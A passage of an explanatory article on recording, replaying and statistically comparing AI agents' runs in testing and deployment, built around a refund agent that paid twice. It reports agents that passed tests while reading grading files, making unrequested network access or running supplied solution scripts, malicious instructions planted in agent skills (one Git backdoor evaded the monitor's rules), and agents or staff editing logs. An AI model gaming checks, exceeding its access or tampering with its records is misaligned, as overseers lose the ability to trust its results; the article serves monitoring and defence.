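If one run contacts only Crossref and another splits its connections equally between Crossref and Bing, their host similarity is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. AgentSpy averages the similarity scores for the three categories, then averages the results across all pairs of runs in a set.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. They compared sets of three runs of the same task with sets that included one or two runs of a different task. The unmixed set had the higher similarity in 92.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Detecting a divergence is harder, because a shop wants to detect a small change in how its agent handles the same kind of request, while the researchers paired each task with the one whose written guidance was least like its own. Even repeated runs of one task had an average similarity of only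 0.60 with GPT-5.6 Terra, so a small change could be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

When people read the records, they found behavior that pass-or-fail tests had missed. Two of the researchers inspected AgentSpy's report on each of the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. In 16 they found activity unrelated to the task: unrequested network access in eight, reading the files used for grading in six, and exploring the machine in five, with some overlap. All six cases of reading the grading files involved DeepSeek V4 Flash. In 15 of the 88, the agent reached the right result without using some or all of the guidance that came with the task, and in two of these it ran the supplied solution script instead of doing the work. The study didn't measure how many of these activities a careful reader could have found in the agent's own log, where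 a command that opens a grading file would often appear too.

Recording system calls has its clearest advantage over the agent's log when attacks are hidden inside scripts. The researchers planted malicious instructions in skills, which are folders of guidance and scripts that an agent loads for particular tasks. They tested one attack from each of five categories and checked the system calls against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy raised an alert in 14 of those 18. It raised no false alarms in the 7 runs where the agent did not carry out the attack, or in 25 other runs with no malicious instruction.

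All four misses were backdoors. The script added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, a program for managing code, as a place the agent might later send its work. No rule matched because the change stayed inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write and nothing had yet left the machine. A rule against new addresses would catch this attack but would also flag tasks that need a new address.

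Recording at this level didn't slow the agents significantly in any of 12 comparisons. With ten runs on each side, though, the researchers could have detected only a large effect.

The machine's record would be less useful for the refund agent. It would show connections to the payment service, but web traffic is usually encrypted, which would hide the order number and amount, and the payment itself happens on someone else's computer. To keep its logs manageable, AgentSpy also leaves out most calls that act on an already open file, so it records that an agent opened a file but not what the agent read. A developer who wants both the content and the side effects needs both records, with shared identifiers or times to match them.

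### Detecting changes and missing entries

An agent that can run commands on the machine where its log is stored may be able to edit the log. So may an employee who would prefer that nobody found the second refund. Chained hashes make such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct a different text with the same fingerprint. In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint covers the entry and the fingerprint before it:

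hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes the arguments of the second refund, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting the fingerprint breaks the match for the next entry, and so on to the end of the log.

A person who controls the whole log can still recompute every fingerprint after the change, or cut off the last entries and leave a shorter but valid chain. The defence is to send entries, or at least the latest fingerprint, to a separate store where the agent's machine can add records but can't read, change or delete them. If the shop sends the fingerprint every minute, it can detect changes to anything older than a minute. Someone other than the person who runs the agent should administer the separate store.

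Neither method can detect an event that never entered the log. If the scaffold crashes before recording a refund, or a script issues one without going through the scaffold, the chain remains intact even though the refund is missing. A false entry also gets a valid fingerprint.

Gaps can arise without tampering. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a chain of services that all stay up while one transfer between them silently drops events. Error rates stay low, and an empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the reporting stopped. A scaffold can reduce the problem by writing one entry before it sends a refund request and another when the answer arrives, so that a crash in between leaves a first entry without a second. To find refunds that bypassed the scaffold, the shop has to compare its log with a record that the agent's software doesn't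 produce, such as the payment service's list of refunds.

### Volume, cost and sampling

Logging full content takes a lot of space, partly because agents like Codex send their entire history with every request. Suppose a run makes 100 model calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Storing every input in full takes 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 5 million. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 20 megabytes per run, or 200 gigabytes a day for a fleet with 10,000 such runs daily. Storing only what each prompt adds to the previous one takes 100,000 tokens per run, or 4 gigabytes a day for the fleet. This loses no information as long as the log also stores the replacement list whenever compaction rewrites the history.

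Many operators save more by keeping only a sample of runs. A random sample is good for measuring common behaviour but bad for finding rare events. If the shop has 10,000 conversations a day and 3 in 1,000 contain a double refund, about 30 customers a day receive too much money. A 1% random sample would contain none of these conversations on 74% of days (0.99^30). For a more serious failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the shop would wait about 1,000 days on average for the first recorded example. Patterns across conversations are even harder to find. If a customer gets the same refund in two separate sessions, independent sampling at 1% keeps both sessions only once in 10,000 cases.

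Software that decides at the start of a run whether to keep it can use only the information available then. OpenTelemetry lists the operation, provider, requested model and server address as important for this choice, but none of them predicts a timeout later in the run. The software can instead hold the whole run until it ends and then decide. The shop could then keep every run that contains an error, a large payment or two refunds for one order, plus a random 1% of the rest. This requires temporary storage, and the random sample is still necessary because the rules catch only failures that someone thought of.

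A log collected this way must also record the probability that the system would keep each run. Suppose 200 of the day's 10,000 conversations contain a timeout, including all 30 with a double refund, and no other rule applies. The shop keeps those 200 and a random 1% of the other 9,800, which is 98. Double refunds then make up 10% of the stored conversations but only 0.3% of all conversations. To recover the true rate, an analyst counts each randomly chosen conversation as 100 and each conversation kept by a rule as 1, so the log must show which were chosen at random.

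## How can a recorded run be replayed?

Engineers use the word "replay" for at least three procedures. Playback means stepping through the stored outputs of a recorded run to see what happened, without generating anything new. Re-execution means running the agent's scaffold again, with recorded answers in place of the model and the tools, to test whether the surrounding software would fail again. Resampling means keeping the run fixed up to some point (the prefix) and letting a model continue afresh from there, to estimate how often a model would act as it did in the recorded run.

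| | Model's outputs | Scaffold | Tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Recorded | Does not run | Recorded |
| Re-execution | Recorded | Runs again | Recorded |
| Resampling | Recorded before the cut, new after it | Runs again after the cut | Recorded before the cut; recorded, simulated or from a sandbox after it |

One product can offer several kinds of replay. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agents with five replay modes, so saying that someone "replayed" a failure means little without naming the mode.

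### Playback

To replay the double refund, an engineer steps through the log from the complaint at 14:02:03 to the closing message at 14:02:45, reading what the model had received by each step. At 14:02:40 the model's input contained no confirmation of the first refund, so the model could not have overlooked one.

Playback can't move money and gives the same result every time, so it's the natural place to start. But it only reproduces what the log already contains, and can't show whether the agent would pay twice again or whether a different scaffold would have prevented the second payment.

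### Re-execution with recorded answers

Programmers developed re-execution to catch bugs that disappear when they run a program a second time. A widely used example is rr, a debugger that began at Mozilla. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that they compute the same results from the same starting state and inputs. rr therefore records only what enters the program from outside and anything inside it that depends on chance, and recomputes the rest.

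In rr the boundary lies between the program and the operating system, so most of the recording consists of what the operating system returned to the program, such as the contents of a file. A program with several threads (parts that run side by side) may fail only when one thread gets ahead of another, so rr runs one thread at a time, records each switch between threads, and uses counters in the processor to repeat the switch at the same point. During replay, rr puts the recorded results into the program's memory without opening the files, and the program continues as if it had just read them. For programs that do little in parallel, recording and replay each take less than twice the normal time.

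Because rr recomputes everything inside the boundary, a developer can inspect values that nobody logged. *OmniLink* (2026) describes a testing tool whose developers used rr to pause a replay at the instruction where a suspicious operation began and examine information missing from their original trace.

An agent's run can be replayed by running the scaffold again with recorded responses in place of the model and the tools. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash of the entire request, including the messages, the model's name and the tool definitions. The system stores each tool response under the tool's name and a hash of the arguments. When the scaffold sends an identical request during replay, it gets the stored response. If no stored response matches, either the scaffold has changed or it depends on something that nobody recorded.

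A store with only these keys would mix up the refund agent's two refund calls, which have the same name and arguments but different results. The replay also needs the order of the calls. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) solves this by numbering each repetition of a call.

The clock is also an input, though it is easy to forget. Re-execution takes seconds, so a scaffold that read the real clock would never trigger the Claude Code bug that followed an hour of idle time. If the scaffold reads recorded times instead, re-execution should reproduce the bug without calling a model. *The Log is the Agent* includes a strict replay mode to catch software that reads the clock directly. When this happens, the replay fails and reports where.

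Re-execution can also test a repair. Chawla and Koul's method lets a developer run some steps live with new code and take the others from the record. They tried it on six small recorded failures, including an agent that used the order number as the refund amount. At the shop, this error would turn an $80 refund for order 5172 into one for $5,172. The test passes the model's recorded request to the repaired refund tool and checks that a cap on the amount blocks the payment. For all six failures, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code.

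The refund tool has to run live in such a test, because if its result comes from the record, the oversized refund reappears no matter what the new code does. To measure the difference, the researchers made 192 small deliberate changes to the repaired tools. Tests that ran the tool live detected 51 of them, and tests that took everything from the record detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 had no effect on the recorded input, and none of the 141 let the recorded unsafe action through. The six agents had three steps each and used a simulated model, so the results confirm that the method works but don't show how many faults it would catch in a large system.

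Suppose the shop changes its scaffold to check an order's payments before allowing a second refund. Re-execution can feed the new scaffold the model's recorded request from 14:02:40 and show whether the scaffold blocks it. But the check is a new call to the payment service, and the log has no response to it, so an engineer must supply one from the service's records. If the scaffold blocks the refund, the model receives a message that was not in the original run, so an engineer would need to run a live model to see what the agent would then tell the customer.

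A re-execution can also have hidden differences from the original even when everything visible matches. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, music and other everyday tasks. With the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each step raised this to 68. Most of the original 29 mismatches were harmless. In 25 of them, the first difference was in text about when a login expires, and at least 24 of those 25 still ended with the same database changes and test results.

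One run passed every check under both settings. The researchers then added the same password-reset request to the end of each version. Both versions returned the same response, but their databases now differed because their random number generators had been in different states, which no check had covered. A match is therefore evidence only about the parts of a run that were compared.

Some tools need no recorded answers because they are fixed programs that compute the same result from the same files. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports rerunning 11,007 simulator calls with input files rebuilt from agents' logs. Of the 5,009 final reports compared, 4,971 were identical to the originals and the rest differed only in line order. *Proof of Execution* (2026) separates such tools from those whose state a developer can save in a snapshot, and from sources that no replay can reproduce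 because they are neither predictable nor recorded. An outside payment service is in the last group unless the shop has stored its answers.

### Why a model may answer differently the second time

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't.

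The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number. A provider processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chips split up long sums. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one the model picks and so affect everything it writes afterwards.

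*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes giving the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

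Thinking Machines Lab showed that a server gives exactly the same results when it receives exactly the same batch, so the variation between runs was not caused by parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. The company rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out the model's arithmetic on the chip, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved kernel.

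Two popular open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added reproducible modes, but these modes don't remove every source of variation. *Vosti* (2026) reports that both still gave mismatched scores for the next token when other serving conditions changed, such as how the server divided long prompts or reused earlier computations.

Speed has been the other obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request needing a reproducible answer can force the whole batch through slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. The slowdown is now shrinking quickly. In November 2026, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues) achieved batch-invariant serving at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing reproducible modes.

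A shop that rents its model from a provider can't install any of this itself. The provider would have to offer reproducible serving and keep the old model, software and chips available. Since providers change their models, Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running a task again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". Exact reproduction would also show only whether this particular prompt leads to a second refund. The next customer will have a different name, order number and complaint, and any of these could change a close decision.

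### How soon repeated runs diverge

One changed token in an agent's run can lead to a different tool call, whereas in a chat it may alter only the wording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, which produced 1,140 traces. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so any difference between runs had to start with the model. The temperature was 1.0, a common default.

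To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, and divided by the length of the longer list:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

The shop's demonstration called look_up_order and then refund, while the production run called look_up_order and then refund twice. Inserting one refund call into the demonstration makes the lists match, and the longer list has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

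The average similarity across all models and tasks was 0.87. Arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69, and fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word. When two runs differed in their tool calls, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. But the tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged three calls, so the first two steps were a large part of each run. Yagubyan recommends a lightweight monitor that compares only an agent's first two tool calls with a reference run. It would miss the double refund, which is the agent's third call.

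Runs that used tools consistently were more often correct. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly where the similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% where it was lower. A hard task could reduce both consistency and accuracy, so making an agent more consistent might not make it more accurate. Differences in arguments had no significant relationship with correctness. Many were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, but a shop can't assume that a difference in the amount of a refund is trivial. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones.

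Longer runs also diverge early. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real programming bugs, with ten attempts at each task in each setup. Runs of the same task often split within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. Between the best and worst of ten identical attempts at the whole benchmark, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation.

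Differences in wording don't always change what an agent does. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeated 20 tasks five times each at temperature 0 with fixed random seeds. It compared the structure of the runs rather than their exact text, and found that the median difference between two runs was zero.

### Resampling from a chosen point

Suppose the shop resamples the refund agent 50 times from the timeout error. If 30 continuations (60%) immediately request a second refund, the original behavior was not a rare outcome. If none do, a smaller risk may remain, as it could after 20 clean demonstrations.

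Where the run is cut affects the result. If the prefix includes reasoning in which the model concludes that the refund failed, nearly every continuation will probably issue the refund again. That would show only that the model acts on its conclusions. To learn how often the model reaches that conclusion, the shop has to cut the run before the reasoning begins.

The 60% would also apply only to this conversation. Estimating a rate for the whole fleet requires prefixes from a representative sample of conversations. Williams and colleagues used this approach to forecast a new model's behaviour before release. Investigators can also edit the prefix before resampling to test what caused an action.

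Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much a fixed prefix helps to reproduce a failure. They took 536 failed runs in which teams of agents had worked on web tasks, and retried each one three times from the beginning and three times with the run kept fixed up to the faulty step. Full reruns reproduced the same failure in 68% of attempts, compared with 81% for reruns with a fixed prefix. All three attempts reproduced the failure in 41% of cases with full reruns and 52% with a fixed prefix. Most prefixes contained only two or three steps. Where nine or more steps stayed fixed, the advantage in single attempts grew to 26 percentage points. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a manual check suggested it was wrong in about 3% of cases.

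The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, with unchanged settings and a temperature of 0. In 39 of the 54, at least one rerun failed. If a developer adds an instruction, reruns a failed task once and sees it succeed, that is therefore little evidence that the instruction helped. A better test compares many continuations with the new instruction to many without it, all from the same prefix.

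A developer can also find where the agent went wrong by resampling from several points in a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) applies this to 47 failed coding runs, using the continuations to estimate the chance of success at each point. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. An engineer who cuts a long run just before the visible error may therefore be resampling from a point where the agent has already failed.

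### Realistic answers without real payments

In one replay by Luan and colleagues, Wikipedia rejected an agent's request for data that the original agent had received without trouble, because the site had received too many requests. This was inconvenient but harmless. If the shop connected 50 continuations to its real payment service, it might send a customer another $80 dozens of times. If it blocked the refund tool instead, the agent would receive an error that never occurred in the original run, which might change its behavior.

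Recorded answers are safe, but the record has no answer when the agent does something new. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) concludes that a replay needs an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record, and that any simulated accounts must be reset to their starting state before each attempt. Developers of driverless cars have a similar problem when they replay logged drives, because the recorded traffic doesn't react if the car brakes earlier than it did in the original drive.

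Answers missing from the log can bias the replay in one direction. Suppose that in some continuations, the refund agent looks up the order's payments before trying again. The original agent never did this, so the log doesn't contain the result. The customer has already received $80, but only the payment service's records show it. A simulator working only from the log might plausibly report that no refund exists, and the agent would then pay twice. The replay would overstate the risk for exactly those continuations in which the agent did the right thing by checking first.

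A sandbox with a restored copy of the payment records would avoid this error, and may be practical for a small shop. Williams and colleagues consider rebuilding the exact state often infeasible for agents that work across a large company's code and internal services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems isn't an option either, because the model could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

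They therefore used a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the result a tool would probably have returned. They tested it on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

- The original run. If the agent repeats a recorded call, the simulator can return the recorded result, including failures such as a lost connection. This helps less when the new model takes a different path.
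- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in an isolated container. The simulator can run commands there and return the true output, provided they need no network or other outside state.
- A searchable database of tool calls and results from other conversations, which shows what a particular tool's answers usually look like.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up real information without changing anything.

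GPT-5.5 continued runs that GPT-5.4 had begun, and a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, then received the shared prefix with two endings, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four; guessing would give 50%. Each aid the researchers tested helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

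The judge could recognise a poor simulation, as the low starting figure shows. But the researchers had improved the simulator's and the judge's instructions against each other over eight rounds, so another judge might notice clues that this one missed. The simulator and the judge also used the same model and may share its blind spots.

More importantly, the judge assessed whether a run looked real, and a false answer can look real. An invented report that no refund exists would easily pass this test if payment services often return such reports. Comparing the amount of misbehaviour in simulated and real runs is a closer check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier runs, the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour were similar to those in OpenAI's real internal traffic, but similar rates don't show that any single run went as it would have in reality.

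The experiment also covered only runs for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code. A container can reproduce the files where a coding agent does much of its work. But the refund agent's most important action happens in another company's accounts, where read-only access could show past payments but not what a new refund request would do.

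## How is a divergence measured?

Suppose the online shop runs its refund agent 10,000 times in tests and finds no violations of its refund policy. The true rate could still be above zero. If the agent breaks the policy in a share p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a behavior occurs in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all miss it falls to 5% when np is about 3. A clean test therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n, or 30 per 100,000 for a test of 10,000 runs.

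If the fleet turns out to break the policy in 1.2 of every 100,000 runs, the clean test is unsurprising, because an agent with that rate would pass it 89% of the time. At 60 per 100,000, the agent would pass only about 0.25% of the time (e⁻⁶), so chance is a poor explanation for the clean result.

Both sets often contain violations. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test runs and 30 of 10,000 production runs contain a double refund. If the underlying rates were equal, each of the 40 cases would be equally likely to come from either set, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would then have a probability of about 0.2%.

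Even when chance could explain a difference between two settings, the agent may still behave differently in them, because the samples may be too small to show it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool for agents that can return a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. Detecting a fall of ten percentage points in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the fall. At $5 to $15 per complex run, one check of 50 scenarios costs $25,000 to $75,000. A sequential test, which evaluates the evidence as it accumulates and stops once the evidence is strong enough, reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments.

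In large fleets, by contrast, differences too small to matter can still be statistically significant. With a million runs on each side, 1,000 violations against 1,100 would be significant at the usual 5% level, though few teams would act on it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) lets the user set a tolerance below which differences don't count.

### Changed tasks or changed behaviour

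A change in the mix of tasks can raise an agent's failure rate even when the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of simple tasks and 2% of complex ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.29% in tests, where 90% of the tasks are simple, and 1.05% in deployment, where only half are.

To remove this effect, the shop can reweight its test results to match the tasks in deployment:

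reweighted test rate = Σₖ dₖtₖ

Here dₖ is the share of deployment tasks of kind k, and tₖ is the agent's failure rate on that kind in tests. If the fleet actually fails 1.60% of the time, the change in task mix explains 0.76 percentage points of the 1.31-point gap between the test and deployment failure rates. The other 0.55 points have another cause, such as changed behaviour or less reliable tools.

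The shop has to sort tasks by what the customer asked for, not by what the agent did. If it classed every run of more than ten steps as complex, an agent that had begun to repeat its tool calls would cause simple tasks to be classed as complex, and the reweighting would hide the fault.

Reweighting also becomes unreliable when the tests contain few tasks of a kind that is common in deployment. If w is the weight of each run, a standard estimate of how many equally weighted runs would be as informative is

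effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, each complex test run has to count nine times as much as each simple one, which makes the 10,000 weighted runs about as informative as 3,600 unweighted ones. If only 100 of the runs had been complex, that figure would be about 400. If none had been complex, tₖ would be unknown and weighting could not supply it. The same problem applies to payment timeouts, which the shop's original demonstration never included.

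Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, keep such cases separate. Let T and D be the failure rates in tests and in deployment, and T* and D* the failure rates on tasks that are common in both. Then

D − T = (T* − T) + (D* − T*) + (D − D*)

The middle term compares the two settings on the same tasks, so it measures changed behaviour. The outer terms measure the effect of the changed mix of tasks. If D − D* is large, the agent is failing on tasks that the tests rarely or never included, and the developer needs new tests. A kind of task that makes up a share p of the tests and q of deployment gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q) among the common tasks, so a kind missing from either set gets zero weight. When tasks don't divide clearly into kinds, the developer can estimate the weights with a classifier that predicts which set each task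 came from. Cai and colleagues developed the method for prediction models, but the arithmetic is the same for agents.

Tracking only the overall error rate can lead to the wrong fix. In a benchmark from *What Changed?* (2026), detectors that tracked only a model's errors raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, even after calibration against false alarms. An engineer who acted on those alarms would have retrained the model unnecessarily.

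### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

People can't read every run in a large fleet, so a grader, usually another language model, labels them. Its sensitivity s is the share of real violations that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of clean runs that it flags. If the true violation rate is θ, the grader will flag a share

m = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the sensitivity is 90%, the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 10 per 100,000. In 100,000 runs the grader flags 9 of the 10 violations and about 100 clean runs. The apparent rate is 109 per 100,000, and only about 8% of the flags are right. Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

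θ = (m − f) / (s − f)

This recovers the true rate of 10, but only if the shop knows the false-alarm rate very precisely:

| Estimated false-alarm rate | Corrected violations per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | 21 |
| 0.10% | 10 |
| 0.11% | −1 |

People would have to check about 380,000 clean runs to estimate f to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. If the shop assumed 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 10 to 11. The correction also becomes unstable when s − f is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the grader is then little better than guessing.

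A shop that uses the same grader on tests and deployment can avoid part of the problem. If the grader's error rates are the same in both, f cancels out of the difference:

θ_deployment − θ_test = (m_deployment − m_test) / (s − f)

Grader error still affects the ratio. If violations doubled from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations, the flagged rate would rise only from 109 to 118 per 100,000, or 8%. The grader may also make more mistakes on real conversations, which are often longer and messier than test cases. If its false-alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the shop would see 20 extra flags per 100,000 even if the agent hadn't changed. People therefore need to check the grader on samples from both tests and deployment.

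Pinterest, the image-sharing site, uses a language model to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain that when violations are rare, grader errors mostly raise the estimate, so the company treats a sudden rise as suspect. It reruns the grader on the same items and has experts check the ones that most affect the estimate. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches a tenth of the measured rate. In the shop's example, the false-alarm rate is more than nine tenths of the measured rate.

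No correction helps if the grader flags nothing, because m, s and f are then all zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. These notes had no effect because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

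### Ratios and zero counts

For rare violations, a ratio often says more than a difference. A rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 is only 0.009 percentage points, but a team that used to handle one serious incident a month would now have ten. Williams and colleagues compare two rates using the symmetric multiplicative factor:

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

The factor is 1 if the rates are equal and 2 if one is double the other, whichever is larger. It is infinite if one rate is zero, so they first smooth each rate. For K violations in N runs, they use

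(K + ½) / (N + 1)

This is Jeffreys smoothing. The older Laplace method, (K + 1)/(N + 2), adds twice as much to the counts, so it changes the estimated rates of rare events more.

Smoothing can produce odd results when the samples differ in size. The shop's clean test of 10,000 runs becomes a rate of 5 per 100,000. If the fleet had 600 violations in a million runs, its rate is higher than the test's by a factor of 12, which fits the earlier conclusion that chance is a poor explanation. If the fleet had only 12 violations, the test's rate appears higher by a factor of 4, even though the test contained no violations. The factor measures the distance between two estimates, and a separate calculation is needed to determine whether chance could explain it.

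For their formal tests of forecasts, Williams and colleagues instead score a predicted rate p by how improbable it makes the observed count:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty after a single violation, which is another reason to smooth.

### Comparing patterns of actions

A violation rate counts only the kinds of violation that someone has defined, and agents with equal scores can behave differently, as they did on the simulated airline help desk. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, therefore argue that evaluators should study an agent's actions as well as its results.

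Developers can compare the steps directly. *Agent Drift* (2026), for example, proposes an index that includes how often an agent uses each tool and how many edits separate one sequence of tool calls from another. To find out whether two sets of runs differ by more than chance, a developer can use a two-sample test. One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of runs within each set to their similarity across the sets:

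MMD = average similarity within tests + average similarity within deployment − 2 × average similarity between them

Suppose two runs have a similarity of 1 if they call the same tools in the same order, and 0 otherwise. In tests, the refund agent looks up the order and pays once in 90% of runs, and looks it up and refuses in 10%. In deployment, it pays once in 80%, refuses in 10% and pays twice in 10%. The average similarity is 0.82 between test runs, 0.66 between deployment runs, and 0.73 between a test run and a deployment run, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is 0.82 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.73 = 0.02. To judge whether 0.02 is large, the developer pools all the runs, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.02 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

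Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether companies that host Meta's Llama models serve the same models that Meta released. Two long answers almost never match exactly, so they counted the positions at which both had the same token. In simulations with about ten answers to each prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression or watermarking. They then tested 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from Meta's originals.

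Newer methods make such checks cheap enough to run continuously. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter the answer. This costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes among 189 services over more than four months of hourly checks. A shop that rents its model could use such a check to find out whether the model has changed since the shop tested it.

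These checks send the same prompts each time, but real customers' requests vary, so a two-sample test on ordinary traffic would also detect changes in the mix of tasks. The shop should compare runs within one kind of task or replay the same cases in both settings.

Bhardwaj reduces each agent run to a "fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and the structure of the output. Hotelling's T² test then compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs, taking into account how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. In experiments with five models, the test had an 86% chance of detecting changes that pass-or-fail results missed entirely. A fingerprint can also change because the agent has improved, as it would if the refund agent began checking for earlier payments before retrying.

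Patterns of permitted actions may also shift before violations begin. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes a simulation with eight types of action, one of them prohibited. A monitor that watched all eight warned a median of 65 steps before the violations became observable, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. However, the researchers designed the simulation so that the permitted actions shifted first. An agent that goes straight to a prohibited action would give no such warning.

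### Repeated looks and many categories

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable if a developer runs it once. If a dashboard runs it every day on an unchanged agent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰), assuming the days are independent. Williams and colleagues track 20 categories of misbehaviour, and 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm on a single day.

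The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 categories, the limit for each test is 0.25%, or about 0.008% if the shop tests all of them daily for a month. This keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect.

Fixed thresholds can do much worse. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that didn't change. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into bins (ten here) and raises an alarm when the share of values in each bin changes by more than a fixed threshold overall. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Fifty records leave only about five per bin, so chance alone changes the shares a lot.

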